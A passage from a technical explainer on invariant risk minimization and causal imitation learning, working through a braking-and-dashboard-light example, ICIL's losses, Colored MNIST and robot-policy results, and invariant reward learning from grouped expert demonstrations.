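The IRMv1 penalty does distinguish the two rules. The gradient of the squared error at $w = 1$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - \hat{Y})\hat{Y}]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. For the pooled rule,

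$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - \hat{Y})\hat{Y}] = \frac{15(\sigma^2 - 15)}{256}$$

This is $-0.29$ in the first town, where the predictions are slightly too large, and $+0.29$ in the second, where they are slightly too small. Doubling each value and then squaring it gives a penalty of 0.34 in each town. The causal rule has no penalty, because its error $N$ is unrelated to its prediction $X_1$.

Summed over both towns, the IRMv1 objective is $1.875 + 0.687\lambda$ for the pooled rule and 30 for the causal rule. The causal rule therefore has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

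To find every rule without a penalty, take a general rule $\hat{Y} = aX_1 + bX_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - \hat{Y})\hat{Y}] = \sigma^2\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big] - b^2$$

With one town, infinitely many pairs $(a, b)$ make this expression zero, including that town's own least-squares rule. With two towns, it has to be zero for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The bracket does not depend on $\sigma^2$, so subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket is zero, and hence $b = 0$. This leaves $a(1-a) = 0$, so $a$ is either 1 or 0. Only the causal rule and the zero rule, which always predicts average braking, have zero penalty in both towns. The zero rule has errors of 20 and 40, so the error term favours the causal rule.

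### How large the penalty has to be

A $\lambda$ just above 41 does not make IRMv1 choose the causal rule, because it can also choose a compromise. Minimizing the objective numerically over all pairs of weights gives these solutions:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on hazard | Weight on light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

At $\lambda = 41$, the best compromise has an objective of 10.7, while the pooled rule and the causal rule both have objectives of about 30. For large $\lambda$, the weight on the light shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda^{1/3}$, so cutting that weight by a factor of ten requires a $\lambda$ about a thousand times as large. Arjovsky and colleagues state that the solutions reach those of IRM only as $\lambda$ tends to infinity. The sample code in their paper weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as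 the error.

The right $\lambda$ also depends on the units. If braking is recorded in units ten times as large, every value of $Y$ shrinks by a factor of 10, the squared errors by 100, and the penalties by 10,000. The causal rule then beats the pooled rule only if $\lambda$ is above about 4,100, although the driving hasn't changed.

This may partly explain a result in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021). They compared IRMv1 with pooled training on four versions of a larger synthetic problem of the same type, drawing the true weights at random. IRMv1 did better in all four versions when the weights came from a distribution with a scale of 0.35, but worse in all four when the scale was 0.1. Xiao and Madhyastha suggest that IRMv1 struggles when the true weights are far from 1, and that a badly tuned $\lambda$ may also contribute.

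### When the bulb breaks

Suppose the bulb fails and the sensor reading stays at 0. The pooled rule still gives the hazard a weight of only $1/16$, so it barely brakes.

| Rule | Error with working bulb (towns 1 and 2) | Penalty in each town | Error with broken bulb (towns 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.92 and 0.96 | 0.34 | 18.8 and 37.6 |
| Causal | 10 and 20 | 0 | 10 and 20 |
| Zero | 20 and 40 | 0 | 20 and 40 |

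With a broken bulb, the pooled rule does almost as badly as a rule that ignores the road. If the reading instead sticks at 100, the pooled rule adds about 94 to every prediction, and its squared error rises to roughly 8,800. The causal rule's error stays the same whatever happens to the light, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it is the only rule whose worst-case error is finite.

Whether the causal rule is better depends on how often the light fails and how badly. If broken bulbs always read 0, the pooled rule has the lower average error until about half the cars have broken bulbs. The causal rule is therefore better when the goal is to limit worst-case error, or when the cue fails for most cars in a new environment.

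These errors also apply only when the expert is driving. When the policy drives, the light shows the policy's own braking. Suppose a hazard appears and stays, and the sensor reports the braking from the previous frame. Ignoring noise, the pooled rule brakes at $1/16$ of the right strength in the first frame and takes 11 frames to reach half, while the causal rule brakes fully in the first frame. In this example, comparing towns would also remove this feedback failure, because the best weight on the light happens to differ between towns.

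### Stable responses and matching features

There are two different things that could stay the same across environments. IRM asks for the action given the features to stay the same. In Lopez-Paz (2026), *Against All Likelihood*, one of the creators of IRM writes the condition for unrestricted predictors trained with cross-entropy as

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

Once the features are known, the environment $E$ gives no further information about the action $Y$. Many methods for adapting a model to a new domain instead require the feature distribution $P(\Phi(X^e))$ to be the same in every environment $e$.

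Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the second requirement can discard real causes. Pedestrians may be common in one town and rare in another, although drivers respond to them in the same way in both. The braking example shows how severe the problem can be. The variance of the prediction $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)^2 + b^2\big] + b^2$$

This is equal in the two towns only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Requiring equal distributions therefore prevents the policy from using the hazard as well as the light, which leaves only the zero rule.

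Arjovsky and colleagues give another example, in which one of two outcomes occurs 50% of the time in one environment and 90% of the time in the other. If that outcome is braking and the features have the same distribution in both environments, the policy has to predict braking equally often in both. A policy that predicts braking half the time can then be right in at most 60% of frames in the second environment: the 50% where it predicts braking and the 10% where the driver does not brake. The paper incorrectly gives this limit as 20%.

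A refinement matches the features separately for each action, so it compares braking frames only with other braking frames. This allows the amount of braking to differ between environments, but it can still fail if the situations that lead to braking differ, for example if drivers in one town mostly brake for pedestrians and drivers in the other mostly brake for cyclists. Matching distributions is safer when only irrelevant features vary, such as the camera angle, and the relevant situations are equally common everywhere.

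### Colored MNIST and later tests

The first well-known test of IRM on images was Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to predict a label that is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so a model that reads every digit correctly can be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match the final label, with exceptions in 20% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other. During training, colour predicts the label with 80% or 90% accuracy, which is better than shape. In the test environment, the exceptions make up 90% of cases, so a model that relies on colour alone is right only 10% of the time.

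| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 percentage points and raised test accuracy by about 50. Its only information about colour being misleading came from the division into environments and the small difference between them in how well colour predicted the label. The greyscale model, whose designers removed the colour by hand, still did about 6 points better on the test.

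When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the experiment, IRM averaged 62.75% accuracy on the test, with a standard deviation of 9.59 points over ten runs. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment reached only 15.24%, as the braking example would suggest. They also proposed finding invariant predictors by training a separate classifier for each environment, to reduce the error in that environment, and predicting with the average of the classifiers. When changing any one classifier alone can't reduce the error in its environment, the average is an invariant predictor, provided the set of allowed classifiers is flexible enough. One version averaged 59.91% with a standard deviation of 2.69 points, so it was more consistent than IRM but no more accurate.

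Colored MNIST shows that IRM can remove a shortcut, in this case colour, under favourable conditions. The relation between colour and label varied between the training environments while the relation between digit and label did not, and the test reversed the colour relation almost completely. The model also made one prediction per image, so its mistakes could not affect later inputs, whereas a driving policy's mistakes can.

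Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They planted three kinds of shortcut in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, varied the shortcuts' strength between two training environments, and reversed them in the test. On the reversed test, IRMv1 beat pooled training in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. They note that IRM would reduce to pooled training if the two training environments were identical.

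The size of the penalty also mattered in another test, in which Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews as clues to whether the review was positive. The name always agreed with the review in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. Misleading names cut the accuracy of pooled training from 75.9% to 57.4%. With $\lambda = 100$, IRMv1's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 67.1%, but its overall test accuracy, averaged over reviews with helpful names, misleading names and no added names, was 70.4%, below pooled training's 73.9%. With $\lambda = 10$, its overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly better than pooled training, but misleading names reduced its accuracy more than with $\lambda = 100$.

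IRM has performed less well on data without planted shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a large benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, on which IRM had no consistent advantage over pooled training. Lopez-Paz also concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM was better than pooled training.

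## Policies built on invariant features

IRM targets spurious cues but does not address feedback. Invariant Causal Imitation Learning (ICIL; Bica et al., NeurIPS 2021) aims to address both. It looks for features that several environments share, clones the expert's behaviour on those features, and discourages actions that lead away from the recorded situations. It learns only from recordings, without a reward, a simulator or further access to the expert. Its setting resembles that of *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), but that reinforcement learning method could use a known reward to identify which features matter.

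### What ICIL assumes

ICIL treats each observation as a mixture of two parts:

$$x^e = q(s, \eta^e)$$

The state $s$, defined more narrowly than usual, contains only what the expert uses to choose actions. The noise $\eta^e$ contains everything else and may differ between environments. In the driving example, the pedestrian belongs to the state, while the scenery and the dashboard light belong to the noise. The mixing function $q$ must be invertible so that a learner can in principle recover both parts from the observation.

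The training environments must differ from one another, but only through interventions on the noise. There must also be no hidden confounders, so the recordings have to include every variable that affects the expert's action or the next state. The two parts follow different rules over time:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \ \text{ is the same everywhere}, \qquad p^e(\eta^e_{t+1} \mid \eta^e_t, a_t) \ \text{ may differ}$$

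The dashboard light fits the second expression, because it comes on after the driver brakes only if the car's bulb works. Bica and colleagues list "dynamics mismatch" among the problems that ICIL handles, but the term covers only the dynamics of the noise. An icy road changes how the state evolves, which violates ICIL's assumption that the state evolves the same way in every environment.

They also assume that the state has the same distribution in every environment. This is a strong assumption in their opening hospital example. If the new hospital admits sicker patients, the distribution changes, even if its doctors would treat any given patient as the original doctors did.

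### The five losses

An encoder $\phi$, shared by all environments, extracts the state features from an observation. Each training environment also has its own encoder for the noise. The policy uses only $\phi$, so it can run in a new environment that has no noise encoder. Training minimizes the sum of five equally weighted losses.

The first loss involves a classifier $c$ that estimates from the state features which environment a frame came from. Training makes the classifier as accurate as possible, while it pushes the encoder towards features that leave the classifier uncertain:

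$$\mathcal{L}_{inv} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(c(\phi(x_i))\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the classifier's estimate. With two environments, it is 0 when the classifier is certain and about 0.69 when it gives each environment a probability of 0.5. This loss prevents the policy from using features that reveal the environment, such as local scenery.

A representation that carried no information would satisfy the classifier loss perfectly. The dynamics loss prevents the encoders from discarding information about how the environment behaves by requiring the state and noise features together to predict the next observation. One network advances the state features by a step, another advances the noise features, and a decoder combines the results into a prediction. The loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the next recorded observation.

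The next loss is the mutual information between the state and noise features, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. A separate network estimates it, and the encoders are trained to reduce it, which prevents them from storing the same information twice.

The encoders could minimize all three of these losses while leaving the state features $s$ blank and storing everything as noise. The action loss prevents this because it is the ordinary cloning loss with $s$ as the policy's input, so $s$ has to contain information that predicts the expert's action.

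The last loss deals with feedback. Before the main training, Bica and colleagues fit an energy model, a network that gives low values to observations like the expert's and high values to others. During training, the policy chooses an action for a recorded observation, the learned dynamics predict the next observation, and the loss is the energy of that prediction. This discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar situations. However, because every prediction starts from a recorded expert observation and covers only one step, the policy learns to stay on the expert's path but does not practice returning to it.

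The mutual information loss conflicts with the purpose of the method. If the expert acts on the state alone, a noise variable can predict the action only if it is correlated with the state, as the dashboard light is with the pedestrian. The loss therefore penalizes storing the light as noise, and noise that is fully independent of the state would contain no spurious cues. The encoders can sometimes avoid the penalty by storing something else as noise, such as the scale on which a sensor reports its readings.

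### Control tasks with copied variables

Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on four control tasks: CartPole; Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing upwards; LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land; and the Atari game BeamRider. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the first three tasks, the imitator received three extra variables, copies of state variables multiplied by a factor. The factor was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and a random number between −1 and 1 in the test.

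Suppose a CartPole expert always pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to. A policy that uses only the copied angle pushes the cart in the correct direction in both training environments, since doubling an angle does not change its sign. In a test with a factor of −0.5, the copy has the opposite sign to the true angle, so the policy pushes the cart in the wrong direction.

ICIL consistently earned higher returns in the unseen environments than the other methods, with 1 to 20 demonstrations from each training environment. On CartPole, cloning did well in its training environments but failed in new ones. Removing the losses in turn on the same task showed that every loss contributed and that the classifier loss mattered most. When Bica and colleagues raised the number of noise variables from 3 to 12, ICIL's returns held up better than cloning's.

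It is less clear why ICIL succeeded. In the simplified example, the direction of the copied angle has the same distribution in both training environments and the same relation to the expert's push, so it passes the classifier's test and would also satisfy IRM. Only a training environment with a negative factor would show that this relation can change. A real CartPole expert weighs several variables, so the scale of each copy matters more than in this example, and comparing the two environments reveals more. Even so, ICIL's success may depend partly on which features a network learns most easily.

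In BeamRider, the training frames were rotated 10 degrees left in one environment and 10 degrees right in the other, and the test frames were upright. The test angle lies between the two training angles, so the experiment tests interpolation. It does not show how ICIL would handle a larger rotation or a different kind of change.

### The intensive-care data

For a medical test, Bica and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The policy had to choose whether to put a patient on a mechanical ventilator, given 52 measurements from each of the last four hours. They formed two training environments and one test environment, each with 2,000 patients, and added 20 noise variables. Each noise variable equalled the doctor's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test environment. These variables are meant to represent medically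 irrelevant conditions that happen to accompany a treatment in some hospitals.

Taken literally, these numbers mean that each variable usually shows the opposite of the doctor's action during training. Cloning can then learn to do the opposite of what the variable shows, which is right in 85% of training cases but only 20% of test cases.

Bica and colleagues compared ICIL with cloning and three other methods that learn from recordings alone. RCAL adds a penalty based on the rewards the policy implies, ValueDICE matches the expert's distribution of observations and actions, and EDM trains the policy together with an energy model. They also tested each with an IRMv1 penalty. The table shows how often each policy agreed with the doctors in the test environment.

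| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| RCAL | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| ValueDICE | 0.794 | 0.766 |
| EDM | 0.786 | 0.781 |
| ICIL | 0.855 | not applicable |

ICIL clearly outperforms cloning, but cloning's accuracy does not fit the description of the noise. If the 20 variables are independent, choosing the opposite of the action most of them indicate is right in more than 99% of training cases and wrong in more than 99% of test cases. Cloning was right in 78.3% of test cases, so it cannot have relied on such a rule. Alternatively, each variable may copy the action with the stated probability and otherwise be random. The variables would then be more reliable in the test than in training, and relying on them would help. Under either interpretation, it is hard to attribute the 7-point gap between ICIL and cloning to the removal of spurious cues.

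The test also provides little evidence about how ICIL would perform in real hospitals. All three patient groups came from one database, and Bica and colleagues created the differences between them by adding the noise variables. Whether ICIL can find cues that arise naturally in medical records remains untested.

### Adding an IRM penalty to imitation

The IRMv1 penalty raised cloning accuracy by less than a point and slightly lowered that of the other three methods. In the control tasks, it generally did not help and made training less stable. Bica and colleagues conclude that applying IRM directly to imitation is not good enough. However, they kept the other settings unchanged and do not report how heavily they weighted the penalty, which can determine whether IRMv1 works. IRMv1's approximation of IRM may also be a cause. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*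 (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features.

The penalty did better in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), which applied it to a different part of the learning process, the classifier that provides the reward in GAIL and a related method, AIRL. If that classifier relies on a spurious cue, it rewards the policy for reproducing the cue.

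In simulated robot tasks, the penalty raised GAIL's average return from 2,163 to 4,291 on Ant, from 942 to 2,353 on HalfCheetah, from 3,080 to 3,316 on Hopper, and from 3,129 to 3,705 on Walker2d. These standard tasks did not test the policies in new environments, so the gains show better training, not better transfer. A gradient penalty unrelated to causality produced part of the improvement on Ant and HalfCheetah, raising returns to 3,292 and 1,983.

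Ovinnikov and Buhmann also report a consistent benefit in a simple navigation task with varied expert routes, but the penalized version earned a higher average return than the unpenalized one in 16 of 32 comparisons, which is no better than chance. The comparisons covered four penalty strengths and four training schedules for each of the two methods.

### Causes that are more common in one environment

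ICIL's classifier loss matches feature distributions, so it carries the risk Arjovsky and colleagues warned about. For example, it penalizes a policy for representing pedestrians if they are more common in one town than in another.

The harm depends on how the losses are weighted. Suppose two towns supply equal amounts of data, pedestrians appear in 20% of frames in one and 5% in the other, and drivers brake exactly when they see a pedestrian. Dropping the pedestrian from the state features would improve the classifier loss by about 0.03 and worsen the action loss by about 0.38. With equal weights, the policy keeps the pedestrian. Dropping it would give a lower total loss if the classifier loss had about 14 times the weight of the action loss. These figures and those in the next paragraph follow from the definitions of the losses but do not appear in the paper.

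Spurious cues can survive in the same way. Suppose half of all patients go on a ventilator and the clinical measurements predict the decision with 85% accuracy. Adding one of the noise variables described for the intensive-care test lowers the action loss by about 0.15 and raises the classifier loss by only 0.003. Adding 20 independent ones lowers the action loss by about 0.42 and raises the classifier loss by about 0.17. Keeping the cues therefore minimizes the sum of the two losses when they are weighted equally. But in the control tasks, the original variables already determine the expert's action, so dropping the copies does not raise the action loss.

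Robot experiments show that matching feature distributions can lower a policy's success rate. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) compares ways of combining demonstrations from two simulated domains, using three tasks and two kinds of visual difference. In the target domain, policies trained only on target demonstrations succeeded 48% of the time on average, and pooling demonstrations from both domains raised this to 71%. Adding a penalty for differences between the two feature distributions lowered it to 50%, removing nearly all the benefit of the extra data. In one case, success fell from 76% to 18%. In conditions not covered by the target demonstrations, the penalty made little difference, with 30% success against 28%. The paper's own method outperformed both, with 78% success in the target domain and 36% in the uncovered conditions.

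### Guarantees that the learned features are the right ones

Bica and colleagues leave a bound on ICIL's error in new environments to future work. *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf, 2022) presents a framework with two theoretical guarantees. The first is identifiability, meaning that the data determine the hidden variables behind the observations. The second is that the resulting policies generalize to unseen environments under "mild assumptions on environmental changes". According to a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation*, the framework uses the relationships between observations, states, actions and rewards.

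An earlier paper on ordinary prediction, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), shows how such a guarantee can work. Its method first trains a variational autoencoder whose assumptions about the hidden variables depend on both the outcome and the environment. With enough variation and unlimited data, the autoencoder recovers each hidden variable separately, though possibly in a different order and on a different scale. In a driving policy, one feature would then track the pedestrian and another the light, instead of both mixing the two.

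The method then looks for the causes of the outcome. Two independent causes of the same outcome become dependent once the outcome is known. If a driver brakes and there is no pedestrian, for example, the traffic light is more likely to be red. Lu and colleagues test pairs of hidden variables for this pattern and train a predictor on the causes they find. In a new environment, the method searches for the hidden variables that best reproduce the observation and passes the causes to the predictor.

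Unlike ICIL, this method allows the causes to have different distributions in different environments. For example, one town can have more pedestrians than another, and this difference may help to identify the hidden variables. The method still requires that there are no hidden confounders and that the outcome's average response to its causes is the same in every environment.

The method can need a lot of variation. The theorem requires at least $k+1$ distinct combinations of outcome and environment, where $k$ is at least twice the number of hidden variables. De Haan and colleagues, for example, used 30 numbers to represent a frame of Pong. Thirty hidden variables would require at least 61 combinations, and hence at least 31 environments if the expert has only two actions. More possible actions would reduce the number of environments needed, and Lu and colleagues note that with enough distinct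 outcomes the method needs no environment labels.

The synthetic experiments are less convincing than the theorem. The outcome depended on one hidden variable, a second hidden variable was a noisy effect of the outcome, and a random neural network mixed both variables into ten observed numbers. The noise in the second variable was much larger in the test data than in training. The average squared error on the test data was 221 for pooled training, 150 for IRM, and 28 for the new method. But the outcome's variance was 1, so always predicting its average would have given an error of about 1. When the mixing was linear, the new method's error was also about 1, while pooled training and IRM had almost no error.

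### Learning without environment labels

ICIL requires a label for the environment each recording came from. *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis et al., 2024) avoids this requirement by generating its own variation. Like ICIL, the method separates each observation into state and noise features. It then alters the noise features slightly, in whichever direction most changes the state features extracted from the reconstructed observation. After several rounds of these alterations, training penalizes the difference between the original and altered state features. In driving, this is like editing the scenery until the representation of the pedestrian changes, then training the encoder to ignore the edit.

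They tested it on an inverted pendulum, a double pendulum, Hopper and BeamRider. In the first three, they multiplied the last three state variables by a random matrix, different in each environment, and appended the results to the observation. They also added random noise to the original three variables, which made the spurious copies more precise than the real causes, much like the brake-light sensor in the two-town example. In BeamRider, they rotated the frames randomly. In unseen environments, their method earned higher returns than methods that used environment labels, including one with a classifier loss like ICIL's.

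The method needs no labels, but it still needs varied data, and its demonstrations came from five environments. Because it is built on GAIL, the policy also has to interact with the environments during training, which rules out hospital use. The representation losses do not determine which features belong to the state, since a blank state would satisfy them, just as it satisfies three of ICIL's losses. That division must therefore depend on what the imitation objective rewards.

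### Labelled domains in recent robot policies

Robot policies also pick up cues other than copies of the action. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a cloned policy performed drastically worse when six irrelevant cubes were removed from around the target. The expert had no reason to react to those cubes, but they were present throughout training.

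Many recent methods for avoiding such cues build on vision-language-action models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *AdvDex* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one on recordings of robot hands, simple grippers and people wearing sensor gloves. A classifier learns to recognize the type of hand, and training reverses its gradient before it reaches the vision-language model, so updates that would have made the hand easier to recognize make it harder. This discourages the policy from relying on the appearance of a particular hand.

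The classifier in *AdvDex* also receives the hand's current position, so it can account for differences in position between the data sources without penalizing the image features for them. This partly addresses the problem with matching overall distributions, but it would not help if one source contained more of a particular object. On a real robot, the classifier loss raised success with unseen objects from 3 to 10 out of 20 trials, and in an unseen environment from 6 to 12 out of 20. The sample is small, but the comparison policy lacked only the classifier loss, so more varied data cannot explain the difference.

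*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) creates labelled domains by altering the camera angle, surroundings, camera type and image quality of existing recordings. One encoder learns to give the same features to a clip however it has been altered. Another learns what clips with the same alteration have in common. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's features for the next few moments and uses that prediction to choose its actions.

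In the main diagnostic test, one group of tasks appeared only from the left during training and another only from the right, and the camera positions were swapped for testing. A cloned policy completed none of the instructed tasks and often did the task associated with the camera position instead, with a "shortcut degree" of 0.73. The new method completed 58% of the tasks and reduced the shortcut degree to 0.05.

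A second test changed the camera, lighting, background or image noise. The new method succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for a policy with a matched architecture that learned from the same altered recordings, so the extra variation alone does not explain the improvement. But Kim and colleagues chose the method's invariances in advance, and these involved a trade-off. OpenVLA-OFT, another robot policy, did better on the original tasks (95.3% against 81.6%) and with altered backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%), although its success fell to 10.4% when the camera moved.

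Other methods organize features around movement. *HEAT* (2026) trains a driving model on several domains by grouping situations according to the path the car takes next, so that scenes leading to similar driving have similar features. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) trains robot policies to predict an abstract representation of movement that is meant to be the same from every camera, and tests them from 10 familiar viewpoints and 15 new ones.

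In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) apply a classifier loss to the task instead of the environment. If each task has its own camera angle in the training data, a policy can infer the task from the image and ignore the instruction. Their classifier is trained to recognize the task from the image features, and a reversed gradient changes those features so that the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. They consider it infeasible to remove all task information when the camera angles differ greatly, and aim instead to keep the image features changing during training so that the policy does not come to depend on them. In simulated and real-world tests, this made the policies more robust and often stopped them from using the image as a shortcut to the task.

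Gerigk and colleagues also found that policies trained on the same demonstrations differed greatly in how much they used the camera angle as a shortcut. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, did not use it at any of the three angle differences tested. Replacing its pretrained vision-language model generally made performance worse, and one replacement, PaliGemma, made the policy especially prone to the shortcut. A comparison between an invariance method and pooled training therefore needs to start both from the same pretrained model.

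## Rewards made invariant in the same way

The invariance methods so far all produce a policy. When the dynamics change, a learned reward may transfer better, because a learner can optimize it again under the new dynamics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes IRL as crucial in that situation.

Fu and colleagues provided some of the best-known evidence for this view. They used their method, AIRL, to learn a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. A GAIL policy copied from the intact robot failed to move forwards and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on the learned reward crawled forwards on the hind legs and scored 130.3, about halfway between the GAIL policy's score and the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

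AIRL's reward transferred well only when it depended on the state alone. A reward that also depends on the action can encode the old dynamics, because it may favour an action for where it used to lead. When a wall in a maze was moved, rewards of that kind encouraged the agent to take its old route, which the wall now blocked. Rewards can also encode the experts' habits.

### How merged demonstrations bias a reward

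Ovinnikov and colleagues study experts who share a goal but pursue it in different ways. Suppose three groups of drivers travel to the same hospital by different but equally good roads. The data contain 40 trips by the motorway, 10 by the river road and one by the back road. Pooled training treats all these trips as expert behaviour without distinguishing the groups, so the learned reward can favour a road just because it appears more often in the data.

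Maximum-entropy IRL, a popular version of inverse reinforcement learning, shows how large this bias can be. It assumes that experts choose better trajectories more often, but not always. When actions have predictable effects, a trajectory $\xi$ has probability

$$p(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\psi^\top \varphi(\xi))}{Z(\psi)}$$

Here $\varphi(\xi)$ lists the trajectory's features, $\psi$ holds their weights, and $\psi^\top \varphi(\xi)$ is the total reward. $Z(\psi)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding 1 to a trajectory's reward makes that trajectory about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

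If the features distinguish the roads, the best fit to the pooled trips gives the motorway a probability of 40/51 and the back road 1/51. The motorway's reward must then exceed the back road's by $\ln 40$, or about 3.7. The hospital example is not in the paper, but the number follows from the model. If roadworks later slow the motorway, a policy trained on this reward will still prefer it to the back road unless the delay lowers the motorway's reward by more than 3.7.

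Learned rewards can also be wrong in states that no demonstration visited. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that rewards that fit the same demonstrations may imply different optimal behaviour in those states. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that has to reach the centre of a square. From four demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL learned a reward that was high only near the demonstrated paths and did not rise steadily towards the goal, so it gives little guidance to an agent that starts elsewhere.

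Rewards learned from people's preferences between trajectories have a similar weakness. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports that these rewards often depend on features that merely correlate with those preferences, and fail when the correlation disappears or reverses.

Ovinnikov and colleagues use a causal graph to explain how the reward can come to depend on the expert's identity. An expert's preferences influence the action, and the action influences the next state. If the reward depends on the states but not the action, the next state can reveal which expert was acting. Restricting the reward to states, which helped AIRL generalize to new dynamics, may therefore make the reward more vulnerable to differences between experts.

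To fix this, they keep the groups separate and treat each group's habits as an intervention on the process that generates the trajectories. They assume that all the experts at least partly pursue the same underlying reward. If some of the drivers were going to the airport, the comparison would not recover a reward for reaching the hospital.

### Deriving the invariance penalty

In the reward version of IRM, the groups of experts serve as the environments and the weights $\psi$ serve as the predictor. If $\mathcal{D}_e$ contains the demonstrations from group $e$, their average log-likelihood is

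$$\ell^e(\psi, \varphi) = \psi^\top \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \log Z(\psi)$$

The gradient of the first term with respect to $\psi$ is the group's average features. The gradient of the second is the average features of trajectories drawn from the model:

$$\nabla_\psi \log Z(\psi) = \frac{1}{Z(\psi)}\sum_\xi \varphi(\xi)\exp(\psi^\top\varphi(\xi)) = \mathbb{E}_p[\varphi(\xi)]$$

As in IRMv1, the method fixes the weights at 1 and penalizes the squared gradient. The penalty for group $e$ is therefore the squared gap between the expert and model averages:

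$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\varphi(\xi)] \right\|^2$$

Training adjusts the network that computes the features to raise the log-likelihood while keeping this gap small in every group. The paper maximizes an objective with a plus sign before the penalty, but its explanation makes clear that the penalty should be subtracted.

Splitting the penalty into two parts shows what it adds to ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. Let $\mu_e$ be the average features of group $e$, $\bar\mu$ the mean of those averages over $K$ groups, and $m$ the model's average. Then

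$$\sum_e \|\mu_e - m\|^2 = \sum_e \|\mu_e - \bar\mu\|^2 + K\|\bar\mu - m\|^2$$

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL already matches the model's feature averages to the experts' overall averages. The penalty also discourages features whose averages differ between groups. In the hospital example, the feature "took the motorway" has averages of 1, 0 and 0, so its spread is 2/3. "Reached the hospital" has an average of 1 in every group, so its spread is 0. A large penalty therefore shrinks the motorway feature but not the hospital feature.

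This split, which is not in the paper, also shows that the penalty can discard a real cause, such as pedestrians, that is more common in one group than in another. ICIL's classifier loss has the same weakness. Computing the model's average separately under each group's conditions would reduce the problem, but the published formula uses one model for all the groups.

### The adversarial version

Calculating $Z(\psi)$ requires summing over all possible trajectories, which is feasible in a small grid but not for a simulated robot. The adversarial version instead uses trajectories sampled from a policy. As in GAIL, the reward comes from a classifier, called the discriminator, that learns to distinguish those trajectories from the experts'.

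Ovinnikov and colleagues add an IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's loss for each group of experts. If $g$ is the discriminator's score for a transition, the logistic function $\sigma(g)$ converts it into a probability that the transition came from an expert. Multiplying the score by $w$ and differentiating the usual classification loss at $w=1$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sigma(g)\,g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}[(1-\sigma(g))\,g]$$

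The penalty is the square of this quantity. When the discriminator's output $\sigma(g)$ is close to 0.5, the penalty is about a quarter of the squared gap between the group's average score and the policy's. It therefore measures much the same thing as the exact version.

The paper proves that the exact and adversarial gradients agree when the policy generates trajectories with the probabilities that the current reward implies. Training meets this condition only approximately because the policy and discriminator keep changing together.

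### The gridworld test

In the first test, simulated experts crossed a grid from the bottom left to the top right, and each of three groups took a different path. One group supplied most of the trajectories, though the counts are 400, 25 and 3 in the figure caption and 40, 10 and 1 in the text.

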